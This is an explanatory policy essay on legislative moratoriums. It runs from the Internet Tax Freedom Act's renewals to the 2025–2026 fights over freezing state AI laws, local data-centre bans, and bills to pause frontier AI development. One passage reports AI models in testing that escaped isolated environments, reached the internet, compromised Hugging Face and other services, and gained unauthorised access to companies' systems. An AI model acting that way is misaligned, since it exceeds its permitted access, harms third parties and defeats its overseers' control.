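The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) lists eight extensions before Congress removed the end date.

| Year of enactment | New end date | Time added to the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | October 2001 | (original three years) |
| 2001 | 1 November 2003 | About two years |
| 2004 | 1 November 2007 | Four years |
| 2007 | 1 November 2014 | Seven years |
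| 2014 | 11 December 2014 | 40 days |
| 2014 | 1 October 2015 | Nearly ten months |
| 2015 | 11 December 2015 | 71 days |
| 2015 | 22 December 2015 | 11 days |
| 2015 | 1 October 2016 | Just over nine months |
| 2016 | None | Permanent |

In 2000, before the first limit ran out, the House voted 352 to 75 to add five years, but the bill did not get through Congress (Olavsrud 2001, *House Panel*). The moratorium lapsed in October 2001, and Congress renewed it that November.

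The next lapse was longer, lasting 13 months. It began on 1 November 2003, two months after the House overwhelmingly approved a permanent ban. Mark (2003), in *'Net Tax Ban Renewal Hopes Fade for 2003*, reported strong support in Congress for some kind of extension, but Senate leaders could not agree on how long it should last or what counted as internet access. President George W. Bush signed the renewal on 3 December 2004 (Congressional Research Service, *Internet Taxation*).

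Each renewal gave opponents a chance to change the terms. Graham had warned in 1998 that internet telephone calls would go untaxed, and the 2004 law let states tax them. More than a third of the Senate repeatedly voted in 2004 for a shorter term and a narrower definition, according to Internet News' *Senate Approves Internet Access Tax Ban*. They did not get the shorter term. The 2004 law also extended the moratorium to broadband connections over telephone lines, which some states had begun to tax.

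From 2014, Congress renewed the internet tax moratorium for short periods in bills that funded the government. Few members would vote against a spending bill because of an 11-day extension of a tax moratorium. Congress then made the moratorium permanent in a trade law, which the Senate passed by 75 to 20, as The Tax Adviser reported. A separate bill might well have passed too, given the earlier majorities.

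State and local governments bore the cost of the moratorium but could not end it. One estimate put that cost at up to $6.5 billion a year, assuming that every state would otherwise have taxed internet access. Extending the ban cost the federal government no revenue from its own taxes on internet access, and customers would have noticed if Congress had let their bills go up. The number of states with the most to lose immediately also fell, as only seven of the original 13 still taxed internet access by 2016. When Congress made the moratorium permanent, it let those seven keep their taxes only until 30 June 2020.

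The states did not get what they wanted from the study either. Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Senate Action on Internet Tax Freedom Legislation*, welcomed a "short-term moratorium" and a search for long-term solutions. The states' main complaint was that a 1992 Supreme Court decision stopped them from making out-of-state sellers collect sales tax unless Congress allowed it. The 1998 House bill had asked the commission to propose a law allowing it, but Congress still had not passed such a law when it made the moratorium permanent in 2016.

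### Senator Cruz's ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, used the internet tax law as a precedent for stopping states from regulating AI. He said at a hearing that in 1998 "Congress enacted a ten-year internet tax moratorium" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The 1998 moratorium was for three years, and the Senate had voted down a four-year version. None of the later extensions was for ten years.

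The internet tax moratorium lasted more than ten years, with interruptions, but only because Congress kept voting to renew it. With a single ten-year term, Congress would not have held the votes in which states won the right to tax internet telephone calls. Cruz also credited the moratorium, together with other decisions, with five straight years of record productivity and investment growth by 2000, but those five years began before the moratorium did.

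His suggestion that a moratorium on state law could help a young industry was better supported. But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the 1998 internet tax law dealt with one well-defined activity and was a poor model for a freeze on AI regulation. The 1998 law still let states regulate how internet companies treated their customers, while the 2025 AI proposal covered almost any law aimed at AI.

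### The proposed freeze on state AI laws

This pause on regulation would have stopped states from enforcing laws about AI models while letting companies continue to train and sell them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had suggested a "learning period" in 2024, citing the internet tax law. He wanted to limit burdensome new federal rules as well as state ones, but the House version restricted only the states.

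Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text of the clause in May 2025. For ten years from enactment, it would bar states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause was in a budget bill that Republicans could pass through the Senate by a simple majority.

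Even the moratorium's defenders did not want it to last ten years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer on the committee, told the hearing, "No one wants this to go on for ten years." A spokesman for Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, said Polis supported a moratorium but would prefer two to four years. Broadband Breakfast (2025), a telecommunications news site, reported that at least one other proposal for a shorter ban was circulating among House Republicans within a week.

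| Version | Length | How it would bind states | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 2025 | Ten years | Direct prohibition | Starting text |
| House, passed 22 May 2025 | Ten years | Direct prohibition | Exempted laws with criminal penalties; covered AI in interstate commerce |
| Senate committee text, June 2025 | Ten years | Condition on new broadband money | States could decline the money |
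| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, end of June 2025 | Five years | Condition on new broadband money | Exempted some child safety, consumer and likeness laws |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three years | Direct prohibition | Covered only laws on how companies develop models |

The House exempted criminal laws from the freeze after consulting consumer groups, chiefly so that states could still prosecute people for AI-made images of child sexual abuse, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The budget bill containing the freeze passed by 215 to 214, but most of the bill concerned taxes and spending, so the vote is poor evidence of how many members supported the freeze.

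In the Senate, Cruz had to make the freeze look like a budget measure, because the chamber's rules restrict non-budget policy in such bills. He made it a condition of new broadband funding and renamed it a "temporary pause". The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this. A state could refuse the money and keep its laws, at least on paper. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the Commerce Secretary could still force the condition on states by refusing to approve their broadband plans.

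The opposition included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from every state, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve her state's law protecting musicians against AI copies of their voices. She had said in May that Congress should not call for a moratorium until it had passed a federal law to replace the state ones.

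Cruz offered Blackburn a five-year freeze, half the original term, and a list of exempt laws. The shorter term did not answer her objection, since Tennessee's law would still have been at risk from the first day. The exemptions did, but they covered only laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems, according to the text in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Cantwell, a committed opponent of the freeze, warned that technology companies would use those words to fight lawsuits over harm to children. She also thought the freeze would apply to decades-old state laws on automated telemarketing calls, because they treat machines differently from human callers.

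Some of her examples assumed a hostile court. But the clause plainly left the exemptions open to dispute, and a company that won a few early cases could have stopped a state from enforcing its law for much of the five years. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the freeze. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

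Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against, so Cruz must have voted to strike his own proposal. The count therefore exaggerates how many senators opposed the idea, but it does show that cutting the term from ten years to five had not won enough support to save the proposal.

### A "messaging amendment"

In February 2026 Obernolte told a conference that the House text had begun as "a messaging amendment" meant to show that Congress should act before the states, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He had not expected it to leave committee and was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. He said it was never intended as a long-term solution.

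His remark about ten years at the original hearing supports his account, but his other arguments that month fit it less well. He told a House subcommittee that state legislators became attached to their own rules and then blocked federal ones, as they had with a privacy bill, and that a moratorium would prevent this. Even if the moratorium started as a message, its supporters soon tried to make it law. House Republicans revised the text to answer critics, and Cruz spent weeks rewriting it to satisfy the Senate's rules.

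Supporters have little reason to choose a time limit carefully if they don't expect the freeze to last that long. Nobody in the 2025 debate offered a calculation like Wyden's to show why Congress needed ten years to write an AI law, or why five would be enough. A ten-year freeze would also have reduced the pressure to write one, because companies that disliked state rules would already have had what they wanted.

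President Trump and the technology industry tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, the NDAA. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," Trump wrote on social media in November, Broadband Breakfast reported. Congress left it out. In December he signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it judged onerous, much as Cruz had proposed. The order exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own purchases of AI.

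State legislators continued to oppose a moratorium. An Ohio senator introduced a resolution that month urging Congress to reject any moratorium, and noted that Congress had already rejected one in both the budget and defence bills, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The resolution went to committee and would not have been binding even if passed.

### The three-year version

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that paired a freeze with federal safety rules. The draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it.

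The draft was much narrower than the 2025 proposals. Its rules of construction preserved state laws of general application, court-made remedies and any law about what happens after a company releases a model. A state could still regulate a chatbot's conversations with children, but could not require the developer to publish a summary of the chatbot's training data, as California does. Federal rules would also have overridden California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models.

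Large developers would have had to hire licensed outside auditors every six months, a requirement that, like the freeze, would have expired after three years. A developer would have faced at most six audits before Congress had to decide again, and probably fewer, because the government first had to license the auditors. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the audits and the shorter term as an attempt to make the trade politically workable.

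Matching end dates gave each side something to lose if the law expired. Companies would want the freeze renewed, and people worried about safety would want the audits renewed. But the draft did not require Congress to renew the two together. States had hoped for a similar exchange in 1998, and Congress extended the tax ban for 18 years without passing the reform the states wanted.

Labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Restricting the freeze to development did not reassure critics, who thought the way companies build models mattered most for safety. The shorter term was little help to states that had already passed a law on the subject.

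The authors then split the draft among several bills to avoid sending one text to as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved its part in July, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the floor. Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. The audit and safety rules went into Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which, as it stood in early December, would have left stronger state laws in force.

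### A data centre moratorium with no date

Most of the AI freezes proposed in 2025 and 2026 would have protected the industry from state law. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed instead to stop construction of the data centres the industry depends on. The Senate bill dates from 25 March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez and 14 other Democrats introduced the House version on 24 June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both went to committee.

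The bill's moratorium on new data centres has no time limit to shorten. It would last until Congress enacted legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Companies that usually oppose safety laws would have a reason to want one, because building could not resume without it. They might also press for a weak law that met the condition.

A minority of 41 senators could also keep construction frozen by filibustering every safety law they thought inadequate. But the filibuster makes the moratorium itself very hard to enact. Companies could still train new models in their existing data centres, so the bill would limit future growth in computing more than current work.

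An opponent of the bill who wanted a compromise could, for example, ask for the pause to end after two years or when a safety law passed, whichever came first. Companies would then benefit from delay, because they could oppose every safety law and start building when the two years ran out.

### Local votes in November 2026

Local governments have been more willing to act. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results favoured new limits or requirements, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Early news reports gave a figure of 33, counted the morning after, when several places had not finished. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures, so the total depends on which ones are included.

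Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstated the result when it reported that voters in nearly all these places had either banned data centres or halted planned ones. Some measures were bans, but others capped electricity use, paused approvals for a limited time or required a public vote on large projects. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one place where the industry won, the defeated measure would only have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

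The measures differed in length and in what they covered.

- Sunbury, Ohio, banned data centres larger than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. More than 78 per cent of voters supported it.
- Granville, Ohio, approved a ban on data centres of any size, with more than 82 per cent in favour.
- A Kansas measure banned data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. It lasts ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it.
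- Several other measures last for a limited period, such as 180 days.

The vote shares for the Ohio towns come from *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, published by the progressive news site Common Dreams. The Kansas terms come from The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

The Sunbury measure blocked a $2 billion data centre that Amazon had planned to start building in 2028. A 180-day pause beginning on election day would have ended in May 2027, so Amazon could have waited without changing its construction schedule, unless it needed a city approval during the pause. A short pause is still useful to a council that needs time to write its first rules for data centres. If the council finishes, the pause can end on schedule and the new rules take over, as happened with the recombinant DNA pause of 1974.

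Amazon cannot wait out Sunbury's 25-megawatt cap as it could a time limit, but a smaller company could still propose a 20-megawatt centre immediately. The cap might not help voters who objected to noise or the loss of farmland. The National Law Review found such caps especially common in the Midwest, where people worried about the strain on the grid and their electricity bills. A cap on power demand addresses those worries better than one on floor space.

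Smartland Energy proposed a $900 million data centre in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, but withdrew its zoning request after residents filled public meetings. Campaigners still collected signatures for a ballot measure limiting data centres to 25 megawatts. Officials first told them they needed 155 signatures, then 212, and they collected 229. More than 76 per cent of voters backed the measure. Without it, another developer could have applied as soon as public attention moved on.

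State law often adds exemptions to these measures by protecting vested rights, which let a developer finish an approved project even if voters later change the rules. In places with many approved projects, a ban could take years to have much effect. Ohio voters approved restrictions in about 20 places, but the state already had 257 data centres. Its governor-elect, the Democrat Amy Acton, supported a statewide moratorium during her campaign.

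A local ban also does not stop a developer from moving to the next town, and may encourage it. Demand for data centres remained strong after the vote, and the National Law Review noted that limits on new construction could raise rents at existing sites, so the owners of those sites would profit from a longer pause. When a 180-day pause comes up for renewal, a town council may hear from these owners as well as from the residents who asked for the pause.

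## Bills to pause frontier AI and the voluntary accord

The data centre moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March 2026 would have let companies keep developing AI models in their existing buildings. On 23 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to restrict the models themselves, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). It would permanently ban AI systems that surpass human abilities and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules.

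The bill would halt work before the rules are written. By early December, members of Congress had published three rival texts under which officials would first write rules and test models, and a company would have to stop only if officials told it to. Six technology executives had also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, which does not legally require any company to stop anything.

### "Match or exceed" human performance

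Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, almost three weeks before introducing it. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they defined superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed" people in many kinds of mental work. Their one-page summary also covered any system that could easily be modified to reach that level. The bill they introduced instead covered an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

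An AI that matched people at a wide range of tasks, without surpassing them, would have been illegal under the first wording and legal under the second. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). People generally use that term for AI that roughly matches human abilities, so the wording of 3 September might have banned a model already in use.

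Both versions also ban any system able to disempower humanity, regardless of how it performs compared with humans. This ability is harder to test than performance, because letting a system try to overthrow a government would be unsafe.

### Systems that could lead to superintelligence

The narrower definition changes less than it seems to, because the bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill calls any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence a "precursor" and lists six. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one. The first precursor listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers.

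The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already do both. If they are right, the bill would immediately outlaw systems that millions of people use. The four verbs also apply well beyond the companies that build AI, because investors fund development and anyone who has downloaded a capable model to a private computer possesses it.

Reason treats this as a drafting failure. The sponsors may have intended it, since Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as designing biochemical weapons. But Senator Bernie Sanders objected in his office's announcement to companies making their products "even more advanced", which suggests a freeze at the present level. A freeze would leave existing models in use, whereas the list of precursors, read literally, would require companies to withdraw them.

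The new department might soften this result. Its tasks would include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company could perhaps keep a model on the market once it had removed them. That might work for knowledge of dangerous viruses, but removing the ability to do AI research would be much harder, because that ability draws on the same programming skills that customers pay for.

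Individuals who violate the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, give up its charter and permanently stop doing business.

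Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an engineer who trained a model despite signs that it might be able to hack into computers could be guilty without wanting it to have that ability. But developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a law that punished only intentional violations would rarely apply.

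### How the pause would end

The pause on advanced AI development has no fixed end date. It would last until the new regulator was "up and running" and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

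The pause in Sanders's data centre bill would also end when a condition is met, but Congress would have to meet that one by passing a law. Here the executive branch would have to act, as in the 2025 pause on gain-of-function research, which has run more than a year past its 120-day deadline, partly for lack of a review board. Creating a new Cabinet department would take much more work than creating one board. The President would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, and the department would then have to hire experts whom AI companies also want.

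A President who wanted to prolong the pause could do so by not nominating anyone. One who disliked it could fill the department quickly and approve weak rules, and the AI companies would have a strong incentive to help. Virologists waiting for their grants had much less influence in Washington than these companies do. The sponsors' condition therefore leaves the length of the pause largely to whoever is President when it begins.

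The condition does not involve foreign governments. The 1982 and 1983 freeze resolutions would have stopped nothing until Moscow agreed, whereas the AI bill would start a US pause without waiting for other countries. The bill puts negotiation after the halt, making it US policy to pursue international agreements and to use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. An opponent could quietly weaken the bill with an amendment that delayed the pause until China adopted a similar one. A less damaging amendment would follow the 1992 nuclear testing law and lift the prohibition if another country went ahead with the prohibited work.

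### Casar's narrower ban

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on social media, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. In an interview released on 11 November he called for a "skinny bill" against it, described this as "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might even win Republican support.

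He had some evidence for the urgency. The day before his post, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

Asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which leaves much unsettled. Reason found that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so the ban on self-improving AI would have to rest on the first precursor. That precursor covers models capable of automating research, whether or not anyone uses them that way, and systems that "greatly accelerate" research done by people. METR's estimate suggests that current models may already be close to that level of acceleration.

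At the September launch, Casar had described something narrower, "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". A bill that banned only AI development done "instead of humans" could let researchers use AI tools but forbid them to hand over the whole process. Officials would have to decide how much human involvement was enough. A company could evade the ban by having a researcher approve each step without reading it, much as a moratorium on biological research can fail if nobody refers the dangerous projects for review.

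Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. In it he raised the possibility that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If a company finished a model every four months and used each to build the next, a 90-day wait would keep the newest model out of that work for most of each cycle. The company could carry on with the previous model, so the rule would slow development but not stop it. Casar replied the same night that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

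A short wait is easier to enforce than a test of meaningful human involvement, because an inspector can check a date. Developers could wait it out, as they can with the 180-day local pauses on data centres. But the wait would apply to every new model, giving evaluators two or three months to examine each one before it contributed to the next.

### The FRONTIER Act

The oldest of the rival bills began as part of the June 2026 draft that paired federal safety rules with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act, with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* called this fast for Congress on any subject.

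The June draft imposed its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The July bill still placed heavier duties on bigger developers. They would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department.

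The bill would not stop a company from training or releasing a model on the day it became law. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work only after deciding that its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that ignored the order could face civil or criminal penalties.

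"Imminent" is a demanding standard. A secretary could invoke it against a model that had escaped its test environment and was attacking hospitals. It fits poorly with a gradual loss of control, in which each new model is only slightly harder to supervise than the last and no single release seems to call for intervention. The secretary would also have to be willing to act. Trump had called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" on 14 September, and his commerce secretary would be unlikely to halt an American company's work on that ground.

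The federal override of state law changed in each version. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its override of state laws made it worse than nothing as written. The July bill's override was narrower. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, it would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models, while states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. By early December, Trahan had published a revised version that left stronger state laws in force.

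Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. He had argued all year that Congress should act before the states did, and the revised bill gave up much of what he wanted because it allowed stricter state rules. The November elections may also have affected the negotiations. Trahan's party had won majorities in both houses for January, so she had less reason to offer Republicans a concession that many Democrats disliked. Her bill still contained no binding federal safety standards, so she had strengthened it mainly by letting states go further.

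Another bill would make any future halt easier to carry out, though it orders none itself. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as FRONTIER. Their bill would require companies developing advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, including cutting off users.

### Licences, growth limits and an 18-month wait

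Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) praised the suggestion of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and said the law should require it. The bill goes further and would set up a licensing system, in which a company needs approval before releasing an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, a review in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) observe that this would in effect make the administration's existing practice a formal requirement. In June, Trump had created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release.

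Licensing changes what happens when officials do nothing. Under FRONTIER, a company could release its model unless the commerce secretary intervened, while under MONITOR, it could not release the model until the regulator approved it. A slow or understaffed regulator would delay releases, just as the lack of an ethics board delayed fetal research for years. The licence covers only release, so a company could finish training a more powerful model while it waited for permission to release the previous one.

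The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the pause that Sanders and Casar want, although it would begin much later. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft within about two weeks. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described the outline as offering "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". She also promised civil penalties and minimum federal protections that states could exceed.

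The draft would give a broader power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what they put into developing frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which is what Casar wants his skinny bill to do.

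A limit on the rate of growth, unlike a freeze, lets companies keep increasing their training computation. If CAISI allowed a company to double its training computation every year, a company that used 10²⁶ operations in 2028 could use eight times as many in 2031. Under a freeze, it would still be using 10²⁶. A growth limit of zero would amount to a freeze, but a company subject to one would probably ask a court whether Congress had meant to authorise it. The draft also lets officials choose the figure, so an administration that disliked limits could set them too high to constrain any company.

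Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Testing before internal use matters for self-improving AI because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent organisations to do the testing. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

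Most of these provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the growth limits could begin in September 2028 at the earliest. Only the commerce secretary's emergency power to order a halt would be available almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, since the government has to recruit evaluators and write standards first. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require the same preparation, but companies would have to stop their most advanced work in the meantime.

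| Text | What stops on the first day | What depends on a later decision | Change between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, systems with a precursor trait, and advanced AI development | When the pause ends, and which models the new department then approves | Superintelligence must now exceed human performance; matching it is no longer enough |
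| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | Suspension of a company's work after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Override of state law narrowed, then dropped for stronger laws |
| MONITOR Act | No training | Approval of each advanced model before release | Schiff moved from compulsory monitors to licensing |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Nothing, unless the commerce secretary orders an emergency halt | Growth limits, safety standards and tests, mostly after 18 months | Outline of 19 November became a draft with growth limits |
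| White House accord | Nothing | Companies' response to their auditors | General commitments acquired deadlines in December |

### The White House accord

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Two days later Trump responded by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

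AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord left open the possibility of regulation but largely consisted of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The executives who had asked for a slowdown got a system of inspection instead. Reagan's opponents had a similar experience in October 1986, when the House gave up a halt to nuclear tests in return for promises about treaties and talks. Unlike the House, though, the companies could not pass a law, so they gave up nothing they could have imposed on one another.

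Trump called the accord "morally binding", MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported, but it is not legally binding. A company that dismissed its auditors might lose the President's favour, which would seriously matter to a firm that needs export licences or government contracts. That pressure depends on Trump wanting the auditors to stay, though, and he had encouraged what he called "self-policing".

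In early December the White House task force on AI set the accord's first deadlines. The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported. The auditors will therefore start a month before the standards exist, so at first they can examine how a company works but not judge it against a common measure.

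The accord has been much quicker than Congress. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing. Most of the SAFE draft's provisions would take effect about 18 months after the bill was signed into law, which might never happen. A later regulator could also build on the audits, much as NIH turned the Asilomar safety rules into conditions of its grants. But the accord has no way to make a company stop if an auditor reports something alarming.

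### China and the United Nations

A statutory pause in the United States would not bind laboratories in China, which is its opponents' main objection. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for a similar secure line, for use when a system failure threatened either country. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* quotes her as wanting it to be "like the Soviet era red phone".

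An incident channel does not limit what either side builds. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and kept adding weapons for more than two decades. The November summit in Shenzhen did not change this. Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it.

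On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He may not have meant the systems that Sanders wants to ban, because he was also announcing that US documents would call all AI "super intelligence". The next day, by contrast, technology executives urged the UN to act on AI, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The General Assembly can recommend limits, as it did for bottom trawling, but it can't compel governments to apply them, and the United States would have little reason to follow a recommendation its President opposed.

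### Arguments over a pause

Supporters of a statutory pause point first to the accidents of summer 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and a Meta model hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access.

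The sponsors argue that companies that are losing control of their current models should not build stronger ones. This is a strong argument against carrying on unchanged, but it doesn't by itself favour a pause over the SAFE draft's inspectors and tests. A pause on new models would also let the existing models, which caused the accidents, keep running unless officials enforced the ban on precursors against them.

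Sanders's office adds that major AI companies had said they would halt if their technology became hard to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. Schiff explained why such promises are hard to keep when he told a conference in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem". A company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors that do not, so each may continue even if all would prefer to slow down together. A law that applied to every American company would remove that problem among them. So would a licensing law, which is presumably why Schiff proposed one.

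The case for a pause in particular is that it would give the rules time to catch up. Congress might need a year to agree on a law, and most of the SAFE draft would not apply for another 18 months. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, as METR's estimate suggests, the government could finish its rules for models that companies had long since surpassed. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, warned that "as the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them." Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, were among the AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill.

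Amodei rejects a pause, although he agrees progress is too fast. In his November outline he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology offers great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wants independent testing of models, government power to block unsafe ones, and independent evaluators inside each company.

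Amodei's point about authoritarian states depends on how far behind they are and how quickly they would catch up during a pause. A short pause that left the United States in the lead would do little harm by his own reasoning, and the sponsors could answer him better if their pause had an end date. His proposal also contrasts with a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Amodei may have changed his mind in six weeks, but his critics can fairly ask which text the company's lobbyists will support.

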